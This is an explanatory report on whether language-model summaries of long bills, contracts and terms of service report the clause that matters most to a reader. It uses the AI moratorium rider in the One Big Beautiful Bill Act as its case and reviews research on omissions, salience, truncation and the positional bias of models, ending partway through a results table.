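# Do Language Model Summaries Report the Clause That Matters Most in Bills, Contracts and Terms of Service?

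## Why can an accurate summary still mislead about a long document?

People commonly use large language models (LLMs) to summarize documents they must act on but seldom read in full, such as bills, contracts and terms of service. Many of these documents contain one provision that matters far more to a given reader than the rest. A provision is a *consequential clause* for a reader if knowing about it could change that reader's decision to vote, sign or accept. A summary can leave out this clause even if every sentence in it is accurate, and the reader can't tell from the summary that anything is missing.

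### The AI clause in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act

On 22 May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, an omnibus bill (one that combines measures on many subjects) built around President Trump's tax cuts. The House version ran to 1,038 pages, according to KPMG's *Full text of "One Big Beautiful Bill Act" as passed by House* (2025). On pages 278–279, U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* included a rider, a provision outside the bill's main subject, that barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Exceptions included laws that make AI easier to deploy and laws that carry criminal penalties.

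Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill. On 3 June she wrote on X that she had not known about the clause, adding, "I would have voted NO if I had known this was in there." The bill had passed by one vote (Washington Examiner), so a single switch would have defeated it. The Senate then voted 99–1 to strip the clause (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill*, 1 July 2025), and the president signed the bill without it three days later (McDermott Will & Emery, *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*).

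Nothing reported about the episode shows that an AI summary was involved. Congressional offices do use AI tools to summarize bills, but Greene's explanation to Fox News was that she thought she should have been able to trust fellow Republicans not to override states' rights. Democratic colleagues said she had not read the bill. The clause was public before the vote. Fortune (2025) covered the proposal six days earlier, and a House committee had already rejected an amendment to delete it, 29 votes to 24, according to *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, a 2026 report from the advocacy group Center for American Progress Action.

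Like Greene, Representative Mike Flood of Nebraska said he had missed something in the bill. He told a town hall that a provision on court orders "was unknown to me when I voted for that", according to The Daily Beast's *Town Hall Erupts at GOP Rep’s Confession About Trump’s ‘Beautiful’ Bill*. Section 70302 of the House text, which fits that description, is headed "Restriction on enforcement". In another version of the bill, the section stopped courts from using appropriated funds to enforce some contempt citations, according to the official summaries in GovInfo's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025).

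Greene's case is useful because she has said publicly which fact would have changed her decision, so we can work out what a useful summary had to report. Mentioning the right section would not have been enough. The moratorium is the third subsection of section 43201, under the heading "Artificial intelligence and information technology modernization initiative". The first subsection gives the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems, and the second lists what the money is for. A summary could have said, "The bill provides $500 million to modernize federal systems with AI." That is true and comes from the right section, but it would not have told Greene about the moratorium. *Surfacing* a clause means stating its effect correctly and prominently enough for a reader to notice it. Here, a summary would have to say at least that states and localities lose a power,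 which power, and for how long.

Even that leaves out some of the clause's possible reach, which depends on how page 281 defines "artificial intelligence system." The definition includes any hardware or utility that operates even partly using AI. Center for American Progress Action argues that, with this wording, the moratorium would have blocked local restrictions on AI data centers. The group is a political opponent of the clause and made the argument in an election year, and a court might have read the words more narrowly. But a summarizer that stopped at page 279 would have missed the definition on which the argument rests.

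### How a model writes a summary, and how much it has to drop

To produce a summary, software converts the document and the instruction ("Summarize this bill in 300 words") into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them to the model. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the summary.

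A language model can summarize a bill without ranking its provisions by importance. It includes a clause if a sentence about that clause is probable, given the document and the words written so far. Those probabilities come from training, in which the model first learns from existing text, including many summaries by people, and developers then adjust it towards answers that human raters or other models scored highly. Its judgments of *salience*, or the importance of each piece of content, therefore depend heavily on what summaries of similar documents tend to contain. For a budget bill, that is likely to be taxes and spending. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which can include an explicit ranking, but the same training shapes that ranking too. If the document is too long for the model to process at once, the software may split it into pieces, have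 the model summarize each one, and then have it summarize the summaries, so a clause has to be kept in every round to reach the final summary.

Some loss is simple arithmetic. The *compression ratio* is the length of the source divided by the length of the summary. A page of the House bill holds about 145 words, so 1,038 pages come to roughly 150,000 words. Senate clerks' reading of the 940-page Senate version offers a rough check: it took some 16 hours, according to PBS (2025), and at 150 words a minute that is 144,000 words. For a 300-word summary of the House bill:

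compression ratio = 150,000 ÷ 300 = 500

The summary keeps one word for every 500 in the source. The bill has 335 numbered sections after its short title and table of contents, so an even split would give each section less than one word. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, put the AI section alone at 450 words, which is longer than the whole summary would be.

A summarizer can meet such a limit by deleting material or by generalizing over it. Generalizing is efficient when provisions are similar. One sentence about cancelling environmental programs and funds from the Inflation Reduction Act can cover more than a dozen consecutive sections of this bill. A rider has few or no similar provisions around it, so a general sentence tends to miss it. The official congressional summary of the House version, reposted as plain text by the GitHub user vwkd (2025) in *One Big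 Beautiful Bill Act*, opens with an overview of about 100 words. According to that overview, the bill changes taxes, spending and the debt limit and "otherwise addresses agencies and programs throughout the federal government". Even that catch-all phrase does not cover the moratorium, which acted on state governments.

Further down, the same official summary handles the clause well. Its entry for section 43201 puts the moratorium before the $500 million, reversing the bill's order, which suggests that somebody judged the moratorium more important. But even this section-by-section summary, which is many times longer than 300 words, has no text for section 44121. That section suspends a rule on staffing standards in long-term care facilities, and may well be the clause that matters most to a nursing home's owner or a resident's family.

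Journalists left out the AI moratorium too. WHYY's *Trump’s big tax bill has passed the House. Here’s what’s inside it*, an explainer of more than a thousand words with Associated Press reporting, mentions a $200 tax on gun silencers and the renaming of a children's savings account, but not the moratorium. A model that learned to summarize from articles like this one would have learned to make the same kind of omission.

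A 300-word summary of a long bill has to leave things out, but it has room for the sentence "The bill stops states from enforcing AI regulation for ten years," which is eleven words, or under 4% of the summary. Whether that sentence appears depends on what counts as important and to whom.

### Faithfulness and coverage

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the source supports what a summary says. *Coverage* is the share of a chosen set of source facts that the summary reports. A failure of faithfulness is called a *hallucination*, which is a statement in the output that is untrue or, in a summary, one that the source does not support. A failure of coverage is called an *omission*, which is important content of the source that the summary leaves out. The definition is limited to important content because every summary leaves out nearly everything in its source.

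An invented example shows how far apart the two can come. The owner of a bakery receives a 30-page contract for ordering software and asks for a summary:

> The bakery may use the software for twelve months and pays $400 a month. The supplier answers support calls on weekdays and backs up the bakery's data every night. Either party may end the agreement if the other commits a serious breach and does not fix it within 30 days.

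Every sentence in the summary is true, but the summary leaves out a clause on page 22 that makes the owner personally liable for everything the bakery owes under the contract. If the business fails, the supplier can pursue the owner's savings and house. The omission is misleading because people expect a summary to include the main points. When it doesn't mention personal liability, they reasonably infer that there is none.

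Two standard measures put numbers on the difference:

precision = statements in the summary that the source supports ÷ all statements in the summary

recall = listed source facts that the summary reports ÷ all listed source facts

Precision measures faithfulness, and recall measures coverage. The bakery summary makes five statements and the contract supports all five, so its precision is 100%. Suppose a lawyer lists six facts that the owner ought to know: the five in the summary and the personal guarantee. Recall is then five out of six, or 83%, even though someone who relied on the summary could lose a house. The score is this high because plain recall gives the guarantee the same weight as the nightly backups. If the lawyer gave the guarantee a weight of ten and every other fact a weight of one, recall would fall to 5 ÷ 15, or 33%.

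A second summary includes the guarantee but wrongly promises support calls every day. Five of its six statements are supported, so its precision drops to 83%. Its unweighted recall is also 83%, because it gets the support hours wrong. The second summary is worse on these two scores, even though almost any owner would be better off with it.

Recall is also harder to measure. Ehud Reiter, who studies computer-generated text, explains in a February 2026 blog post, *Dont ignore omissions!*, that evaluators usually look for hallucinations by splitting a text into claims and checking whether each is true. To find omissions, they first need a list of what the text should have contained, and drawing up that list takes knowledge of the subject and of what matters to the user. Reiter suspects that this difficulty is part of why researchers have neglected omissions.

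As evidence that researchers neglect omissions, Reiter did a quick count of papers at two leading conferences on language technology. A search for "hallucination" returned 96 papers for ACL 2025 and 64 for EMNLP 2025, while a search for "omission" returned none for ACL and one for EMNLP. In an archive of the field's papers from early 2024, the ratio was only about five to one. These keyword searches are a fair sign of where attention has gone, but they are a poor measure of how much is known because they miss work that describes the same failure as low recall, poor coverage or missing content.

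There is some reason to think omissions deserve more attention. Reiter cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues that tested model recommendations on 100 real medical cases. In 23% of the cases, the models gave responses that could cause serious harm, and 76% of those were omissions. The study tested medical advice, not summaries, and Reiter knows of no published work outside medicine that has found omissions to be the bigger problem. In law he has only an anecdote about a company, working with one of his students, that considers omissions its biggest problem with LLMs.

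### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Much of the evidence about language models and legal documents comes from tests in which the model did not write a summary. Three tasks need to be kept separate.

The first is the *unprompted summary*, in which the user asks for a summary without pointing to any particular clause. The model then has to select what to include from everything in the document.

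The second is answering a question about a *named clause type*, such as "Does this contract contain a personal guarantee?" Whoever wrote the question has already judged that personal guarantees matter, so the model only has to find the clause and read it correctly.

The third is detecting a *planted error*. Researchers alter a document, for instance by changing a figure or inserting a contradiction, and ask the model to find the error. The request indicates that there may be an error, and the error often conflicts with something elsewhere in the text. But a consequential clause can be consistent with everything around it, as Section 43201 was with itself and the rest of the bill.

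A model that correctly answers a question about a specific clause may still omit that clause from an unprompted summary. Greene's vote shows why this matters. An aide who asked "Does this bill limit state laws on AI?" could have found the answer with a search box, but a reader who does not suspect such a clause has no reason to ask about it. For contracts, a lawyer can partly solve this problem by writing a checklist of dangerous clause types and asking the model about each one. This works only for the clause types on the list. Lists for leases or loan agreements can be fairly complete because those documents resemble one another, but an omnibus bill can do almost anything. Few people writing a checklist for a tax bill in May 2025 would have thought to include states' power to regulate AI.

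Failing a question about a named clause predicts how a model will summarize that clause better than passing does. A model that cannot find a personal guarantee when asked about it is unlikely to report one correctly without being asked, so scores on such questions give a rough upper limit on how well its summaries will report these clauses. Scores on finding planted errors do not provide such a limit, because a model can be good at noticing that two dates conflict and still have no tendency to mention a clause that conflicts with nothing.

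## What makes a clause consequential, and do models rank clauses the same way?

How much a clause matters to a reader depends mostly on five things. The first is the size of its effect, since losing a house is worse than paying a $50 late fee. The second is the chance that it will ever apply, since a penalty for something the reader never does won't affect them. The third is the number of people it affects, which matters to legislators and others who decide on behalf of a group. The fourth is whether it can be reversed, since a bad term that the reader can cancel next month is easier to accept than a permanent waiver of the right to sue. The fifth is whether the reader would have expected it, since an unexpected clause matters more. Rent is the largest cost in most leases, but a tenant knows the rent before opening the document, so reading it there is unlikely to change their mind.

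By these standards the AI moratorium ranked high for a legislator like Greene, because it applied to every state and few people would look for it in a tax bill. It was weakest on permanence, because a later Congress could have repealed it.

Multiplying the size of a loss by its probability gives an expected loss, which is a useful first estimate. Suppose the bakery owner from the earlier example also rents a shop, on a five-year lease with this clause:

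> The landlord may end this lease on 60 days' notice if it sells the building.

The owner has spent $90,000 on drains, ventilation and built-in ovens that have to stay behind. If there is a 20% chance of a sale within five years, then:

expected loss = 0.20 × $90,000 = $18,000

Many owners would refuse to sign on those terms, or would ask for compensation. For the landlord, the same clause is a right that costs nothing to hold, and overlooking it when signing would do no harm. The landlord has more reason to worry about a promise to repair the roof, which benefits the bakery. A summary that ranks the clauses the same way for both parties will get the order wrong for at least one of them.

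Expected loss leaves out reversibility. A 1% chance of losing a $400,000 house and a guaranteed $4,000 fee have the same expected loss, but most people would rather pay the fee, because they could recover from it.

### Ranking lease clauses for one party

In *What to Read in a Contract?*, Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022) built an early system that summarizes a lease for either the tenant or the landlord. A classifier first sorts the sentences into obligations (what the party must do), entitlements (what it can do) and prohibitions (what it cannot do). A second model ranks the sentences in each category by importance to that party, and the summary includes up to ten of the highest-ranked sentences from each.

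The researchers trained the ranking model on human judgments. They first asked annotators to score sentences from 0 to 5, but the scores agreed poorly, a problem that anyone who writes a severity scale for clauses also faces. So they showed lawyers four sentences at a time from one lease and asked which was the most important for a named party and which was the least. Each answer orders five of the six possible pairs. If A is the most important and D the least, only the order of B and C is unknown. Three lawyers worked through 4,950 such sets, drawn from 3,300 sentences in 11 leases, with two lawyers judging each set.

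To turn these judgments into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each clause a positive number, its strength *s*, and assumes that:

P(clause i beats clause j) = s_i ÷ (s_i + s_j)

Software then finds the strengths that make the lawyers' choices most probable. Suppose an invented lease has three clauses: A makes the tenant pay for any legal claim against the landlord, B sets a late fee, and C requires the tenant to keep the premises tidy. Lawyers put A above B in 8 of 12 comparisons and B above C in 9 of 12, and they never compare A with C. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so C's can be set to 1. B's is then 3, because 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 9/12, and A's is 6, because 6 ÷ (6 + 3) = 8/12. The ranking is A, B, C. The strengths also imply that lawyers would put A above C about 86% of the time, because 6 ÷ (6 + 1) ≈ 0.86.

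In the same way, the researchers obtained 293,368 ranked pairs from the 11 leases. The lawyers' answers directly settled at most 49,500 of these (4,950 sets × 2 lawyers × 5 pairs), so the researchers inferred most of them. When they split the judgments randomly into two halves and ranked the sentences from each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean identical order. Lawyers therefore agree a good deal, but far from completely, about what matters in a lease.

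The rankings depended on the party. When comparing a prohibition with an entitlement, the lawyers ranked the prohibition as more important in about 61% of pairs for tenants but only 44% for landlords. The researchers had not defined importance, but the lawyers later explained some of their choices. They considered size, ranking a blanket promise to cover the other side's losses above the cost of alterations because the promise has no upper limit, and probability, ranking liabilities from likely events above those from unlikely ones. However, their instructions mentioned review and compliance, so they may have ranked clauses by what a careful lawyer would check, which can differ from what would stop a client from signing.

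The trained ranker, built on the 2019 language model RoBERTa, picked the more important sentence of a pair about 70% of the time, against 51% for always giving the more common answer. Whole summaries were scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for putting the right sentences near the top. With reference summaries of 5% of the lease, the researchers' system scored 0.32, compared with 0.19 for the best standard method and 0.17 for picking sentences at random. Several of the standard methods choose the sentences that have the most in common with the rest of the document, which is evidently a poor guide to what lawyers consider important in a lease. The researchers' system was still well short of the 0.63 that the lawyers' own rankings would have scored with the same classifier.

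Two lawyers also graded summaries of two leases. They gave the system's summaries 3.5 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.1 for the reference summaries, which were based on other lawyers' rankings. With so few leases the difference may be noise, but it is a reason not to treat one set of expert rankings as the truth.

The system can miss consequential clauses. It discards sentences that define terms, although the definition of "artificial intelligence system" determined how far the House moratorium would have reached. It also discards sentences that name neither party. The researchers give the example of a requirement that "the apartment has to be handed over freshly renovated", which could cost a tenant thousands. Bradley-Terry strengths are also relative, so even a lease with nothing that would change anyone's decision has a top ten. A system meant to warn readers therefore needs some absolute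 threshold as well.

The researchers also briefly tried ChatGPT, but it invented content and ran into its length limit. Current models can read a whole lease, so that attempt has little bearing on them.

### Measuring the unexpected

Departure from expectation is the easiest of the five ingredients to put a number on, because language models already work with probabilities. The *surprise* of a clause, also called its surprisal, is:

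surprise = −log₂ p(clause | rest of the document)

Here *p* is the probability that a model gives to the clause after reading the rest of the document. Surprise is measured in bits. A clause with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 1 bit, and a clause with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits.

Every extra word lowers the probability of an exact wording, so a long paragraph of boilerplate can look more surprising than a short, strange clause. It is better to compare meanings, for instance by estimating how likely this lease is to let the landlord end it early. Surprise is also only one factor in whether a clause is consequential. The street address in a lease is nearly impossible to guess, but it hardly ever changes a decision.

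Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, ran the closest thing to a large test of surprise in contracts. They took three real contracts from US court files: a concert booking, a law firm's fee agreement and a bottle supply contract. In each, they hid a clause and described a dispute that it would settle. Models, lawyers and laypeople read the rest of the contract and chose between four accounts of what the parties had agreed. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were right 88% of the time, compared with 59% for lawyers, 55% for laypeople and 25% expected from guessing. On another 119 commercial contracts, mostly from 2026, the models were right 87% of the time.

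In that larger set, the models recovered the hidden clause 93.6% of the time when it matched the usual market or legal default, but only 59.8% of the time when it reversed that default. A model sorted the clauses into these two groups, and Arbel and Hoffman treat the split as only suggestive. But accuracy also fell, from 88% to 60%, when they rewrote the three original contracts to favor the other side. Given only a contract's title, the models still got 68%, so much of their success came from knowing what such contracts usually contain.

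All six models erred on the same five contracts, and in each the hidden clause reversed a convention. One license, for example, let the customer pass its rights to anyone without asking. In a follow-up question on the bottle contract, models had to say what price the supplier could charge for unwanted stock. All 84 answers were wrong. In 81 of them, models chose the price printed in the contract's first section instead of the one set by the hidden clause.

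These results measure how well models predict a clause they could not see. A summarizer has the clause in its input, so any link to summarizing is an inference. A model with strong expectations about leases might describe the standard term instead of an unusual one, or omit the unusual one. Or it might report the unusual term because it stands out.

Some evidence suggests that surprising content can be central. *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026), a study of the people, places and things that texts mention, found that the most salient ones were more surprising than the rest, even after allowing for position and length. But they also made the surrounding text easier to predict. A rider is surprising but doesn't make the rest of the bill easier to predict. Knowing that a tax bill restricts state AI laws, for example, is little help in guessing its tax rates.

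A clause can also be normal for the document and still surprise the reader. A lawyer expects a personal guarantee in many small-business contracts, and a baker may never have heard of one. Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, put both viewpoints into one formula. Let *d* be the share of the document that a piece of information takes up, and *k* its share of what the reader already knows or expects. Then:

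importance = (1 ÷ C) × d^α ÷ k^β

C is a constant that makes the scores add up to 1, and α and β set the weights of the document and the reader's knowledge. The House bill illustrates the effect of β. The AI section's 450 words are about 0.3% of the bill, so *d* is 0.003. Suppose tax cuts take up 20% of the bill, and a legislator expects that share but gives the moratorium a *k* of 0.0001. With α and β both at 1, and leaving out C, tax cuts score 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1 and the moratorium scores 0.003 ÷ 0.0001 = 30. If β is 0, only the document counts, and tax cuts score 67 times as high as the moratorium.

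The formula has no term for harm, so an unexpected sentence that renames a post office would score as high as the moratorium. Peyrard offers a partial fix, lowering *k* for whatever a particular reader cares about. Most earlier summarization methods concentrated on *d*. Experiments are needed to find out what LLMs weigh.

### What models keep when space runs out

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes, Schlötterer et al., 2025) measured which content models treat as most important by limiting the length of their summaries. Models summarized each document in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, and the study assumed that a model drops the least important content first. The content that remains in the 10-word summary is, under this test, the most salient to the model.

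To track content across lengths, the researchers used questions. GPT-4o read sample summaries and wrote questions that most documents of that type would answer, such as what treatment a medical trial tested. Another model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into small factual claims. A third checked which of those claims each summary supported. For question *t* and a summary of *l* words:

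score(t, l) = claims in the answer that the summary supports ÷ all claims in the answer

The *content salience map* of a document is the table of these scores, with a row for each question and a column for each length. If the answer to "When can the landlord end the lease?" contains four claims, and the five summaries support none, none, one, two and three of them, the row for that question is 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75. Averaging each question's row over the documents that answer it gives a map for the whole collection.

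The study covered 13 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o, and four collections: 200 abstracts of medical trials, 185 related-work sections from papers on language technology, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. The models showed a clear order of priority. In summaries of the trial abstracts, the trial's focus and the condition it treated appeared even at 10 words, while its design and statistical significance mostly appeared only at 100 words or more. Each model was consistent across repeated summaries of the same text, with agreement of about 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Different models also made broadly similar choices, and two models from the same company did not reliably agree more than two from different companies.

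The models' summaries matched people's judgments much less closely. Eighteen experts rated how important each question was, and the average correlation between their ratings and the models' summaries was 0.24, with the best model reaching 0.35. All three physicians gave the question about statistically significant results the top score of 5, while the models' summaries implied a score of 2.5 on the same scale. Part of the gap arises because the experts did not always agree with one another, which limits how closely a model can match them. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for meetings but only 0.16 for astrophysics. However, the correlation between experts and models was weak even for meetings.

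Models' stated priorities were a poor guide to what their summaries included. The researchers gave models the same rating task as the experts, and the models' ratings correlated with what they kept in their summaries at 0.33 on average, and at no more than 0.56 for any model. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.53, while what it kept in its summaries correlated with the experts' ratings at only 0.25. A model can therefore rate a topic as essential and then leave it out, so finding out what a model omits requires checking its summaries.

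The method can miss riders because it only tracks questions that can be answered from most documents of a type, a weakness it shares with checklists of clause types. A content salience map built this way could look excellent even if every summary missed the moratorium.

### Later models, and one legal test

None of those collections contains legal texts, and the models are now old. Later studies mostly support the finding that models share priorities. For *What Matters to an LLM?*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 274,330 summaries of news articles and conversations from seven models, the newest of them DeepSeek-V3.1. They scored each word by how many of ten summaries, from 10 to 100 words long, contained it. The models' choices resembled one another and differed sharply from those of older methods based on word counts or opening sentences. Unlike in the earlier study, models from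 the same family tended to make similar choices. Names and central events scored highest, and supporting details fell in the middle. The researchers could also predict a model's choices fairly well from its internal activity while it processed the text, so the ranking exists inside the model even if asking the model does not reveal it.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, applied the shrinking-length test to eight models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The models answered questions on contested topics rather than summarizing. Even when given 1,000 words, no model covered more than 58.4% of the listed arguments, and all eight leaned the same way politically in which arguments they emphasized.

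The only legal test in this line of work used court judgments. In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2026) had eight small open models summarize 1,049 Canadian cases with a plain request for a summary. Annotators had marked the sentences that state the issue, the reasons and the conclusion, which make up less than 8% of the text. Depending on the model, summaries left out between 28% and 47% of the important facts in those sentences and misstated between 3% and 6%. Conclusions fared better than issues or reasons. Coverage generally improved with model size, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, so the omission rates probably overstate what a leading model would leave out.

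A newer study, *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026), instead found some agreement between models and people. The researchers used 120 web pages on which at least twelve people had highlighted passages for themselves. They asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 to rank the sentences by importance, then took the top fifth of each ranking. GPT-5.4's top fifth included 38.4% of the sentences that the crowd had marked most, against 19.9% of unmarked sentences of similar length and position. That gap was about as large as the one for a single human reader, and Claude Opus 5 did slightly better. Both researchers work for Glasp, which makes a highlighting tool.

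Nakayashiki and Watanabe say they cannot fully explain why their results conflict with those of Trienes and colleagues. Newer models and a different task may both be part of the reason. They asked for an explicit ranking, and GPT-4o had also agreed with experts better when it rated topics than when it summarized. Wording also mattered, since asking which sentences a typical reader would highlight halved the effect. Even so, the passages a crowd favors are a poor guide to which clauses are consequential. Twelve casual readers might all pass over the clause about selling the building, though it matters to one tenant with $90,000 of fittings.

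### Short clauses outside the main subject

None of these experiments placed a short, unrelated clause in a long document and checked whether summaries mentioned it. Applying their results to riders is therefore conjecture, and the evidence is mixed.

A rider takes up little of the text and shares little vocabulary with its surroundings. Methods that reward shared vocabulary did barely better than chance on leases, but LLMs choose differently, so that result does not necessarily apply to them. Rarity alone does not seem to keep a topic out of summaries either. Only 26% of the trial abstracts in the study by Trienes and colleagues mentioned adverse effects, but when they did, the summaries kept a steady share of that information. Adverse effects are a standard topic in reports of medical trials, though, unlike state AI laws in tax bills. A plausible guess is that a clause is more likely to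 be left out for being unusual in its type of document than for being short.

Heavy compression probably makes models worse at picking out the clauses that matter. In the highlighting study, GPT-5.4's advantage fell by more than half when it could keep only 5% of the sentences instead of 20%. A 300-word summary of the House bill keeps far less than 5%.

The similarity between models also makes a second model's summary less useful as a check on the first. Models from different companies kept much the same content in summaries of abstracts and news, and they tended to miss the same hidden contract terms. If they also tend to miss the same riders, an aide who gets summaries of a bill from three companies' models, none of which mentions a rider, has weaker evidence that the bill contains none than if three people had each read the bill and reported none.

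## Does it matter how long the document is and where the clause sits?

A model can only report a clause it receives. Its *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can process at once, including the instructions and the document. *The Position Curse* (2026) lists windows of about a million tokens for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April 2026. At roughly four tokens for every three words, the House bill is about 200,000 tokens long, so either model could process all of it at once. Many smaller models are limited to 128,000 tokens, and a product that summarizes bills may set a lower limit than the model it runs on.

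### How a clause can vanish before the final summary

The simplest way to handle a document that is too long is to cut it, and where the software cuts determines which clauses are lost. With a limit of 100,000 tokens, about half of the House bill, software that keeps the first half keeps page 278, where the AI moratorium begins. Software that keeps 50,000 tokens from each end loses everything from about page 260 to page 778, including the moratorium. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 26 models, cut out the middle when an input exceeded a model's window, while other researchers trim the end. Unless the product displays a warning, the reader can't tell that the model received only part of the document.

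The usual alternative is to have the model summarize the document in chunks and then summarize the summaries. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) tested this on US court cases averaging 156,000 tokens, split into chunks of 8,000 tokens. In each later round, the software joined neighboring summaries into chunks of up to 8,000 tokens, and the model summarized those.

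The House bill would make 25 such chunks. If each chunk's summary were 1,000 tokens long, the model would need four merges to combine them and a fifth to write the final summary, so a clause would have to be kept in three rounds of summarizing. With an 80% chance of being kept each time, it would appear in the final summary about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). But the rounds are unlikely to be equally risky. The AI section is 0.3% of the bill but around 7% of an 8,000-token chunk, so a rider like this is most likely to be kept in the first round. In later rounds, it has to share space with the tax cuts again.

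Merging can also introduce errors, since a mistake in an early summary carries over into later ones. Ou and Lapata reduced this problem by giving the model passages from the source at each merge. In one version, the software used the chunk's summary as a search query to find those passages. That helps correct statements in the summary, but it is unlikely to recover a clause the summary left out, because the query doesn't include it.

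Some systems instead keep a running summary and update it after each new part. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) traced how one fact disappeared from a running summary that the model gpt-6-luna kept over 50 sessions with a user. After session 8, the user's favorite skincare brand appeared 40% of the way through the summary. By session 30, the summary had grown from 340 to 1,255 words, and the brand was 93% of the way through. The next five rewrites exceeded the word budget, so the software cut text from the end of each, which removed the brand.

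The last route is *retrieval*, in which software splits the document into passages and gives the model only those that best match the user's request. This works well for "Does this bill limit state laws on AI?" because the relevant passage contains similar words. "Summarize this bill" matches no passage in particular, so the software could easily leave out a rider, and the model would then be unable to report it.

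### Lost in the middle

Even when the whole document fits in a model's context window, a clause's position can affect how well the model uses it. The best-known evidence is *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues. As *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) recounts, they asked models to answer a question from a set of documents, or to look up an entry in a long list, and varied the position of the relevant item. Accuracy was highest when the item was at the very beginning or end and fell when it was in the middle, by more than 20 percentage points for GPT-3.5.

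The design of the models may be part of the cause. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) showed mathematically that the U shape exists before any training, and found it in untrained versions of GPT-2 and Qwen2. In these models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the opening of a document influences everything that follows. The final token has a direct path to the output. Tokens in the middle have neither advantage. But training can offset this. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that further training on long texts made one model, Hunyuan-A13B, considerably better at using facts from the middle.

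The finding is also a bad reason for software to cut the middle of an overlong document, though some have drawn that inference because models use the middle least. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that models can still use text that is hard for them to use, and cutting it removes that possibility.

### Misreporting the middle and leaving it out

*Lost in the Middle* tested models on questions with known answers. In summaries, a clause's position could affect faithfulness, coverage or both. A summary that is less faithful to the middle of a document might give the wrong length for the AI moratorium, while one that covers the middle less might leave it out.

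In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) tested whether the position of information in the source affects how faithfully models summarize it, using six collections of news and scientific texts. Four had 100 examples each, with five documents or sections per example. The other two had 10 and 100 documents per example. Only the last collection was very long, at about 88,000 words per example, and the others averaged under 8,000. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral, with Claude Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the longest collection.

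To separate faithfulness from coverage, the researchers matched each summary sentence to the document that best supported it, then scored how strong that support was. They illustrate the reason with a summary of five sentences, each faithful to a different one of five documents. Checking the whole summary against each document separately would give every document a score of 20%, although nothing in the summary is wrong.

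On most of the collections, the summaries were less faithful to middle documents than to the first or last. The exceptions were Mixtral, which mainly favored the beginning, and Gemini, which did better on the middle of the longest inputs. In a separate analysis, coverage showed either a similar U shape or a preference for the beginning. Both claims had some support for models of that period, but the coverage analysis measured how much of a summary each document supported, not whether the summary included the document's most important fact.

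The researchers also reordered the documents for GPT-4o, placing those most similar to a human-written summary first, in the middle or last. These are the faithfulness scores, out of 100:

| Collection | Original order | Important first | Important in middle | Important last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
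| MultiNews (news) | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience (related papers) | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay (100 documents) | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The table only partly supports Wan and colleagues' conclusion that models are less faithful when the important documents are in the middle. The middle was the worst position in two collections and the best in two others. Moving the important documents there caused the largest average change from the original order, 4.3 points, but that average counts improvements as well as declines. The biggest effect was in the longest collection, where putting the important documents last instead of first raised the score by 21.9 points.

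None of the remedies worked well. Telling GPT-4o to focus on the beginning, middle or end helped somewhat, though not always in the intended place. On PubMed, for example, telling it to focus on the top documents gave the best results for the middle. Merging separate summaries, updating a running summary, and combining summaries of every possible ordering all produced less faithful summaries than a plain request did. The running summary also tended to stay faithful to only the first or last document. These tests measured faithfulness, so a method that did badly on them could still be good at keeping clauses in.

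### What summaries of long court cases leave out

In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) measured omissions directly in much longer legal documents. They collected 100 US civil rights cases, most filed in 2025, each with a summary written by a legal expert. The set included 20 cases at each of five approximate lengths, from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Twelve models summarized the cases.

Legal experts designed the main test, a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date, the remedy sought, court rulings and settlement terms. A grading model extracted the information for each item from the expert's summary and from the summary being tested, then compared the two. GAVEL calculates recall and precision from these matches, so its precision measures agreement with the expert's summary rather than the court documents. Some partial matches count as half a match.

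| Model | Context window (tokens) | Precision | Recall | Recall, 32K cases | Recall, 512K cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1M | 57.4 | 59.3 | 64.6 | 50.7 |
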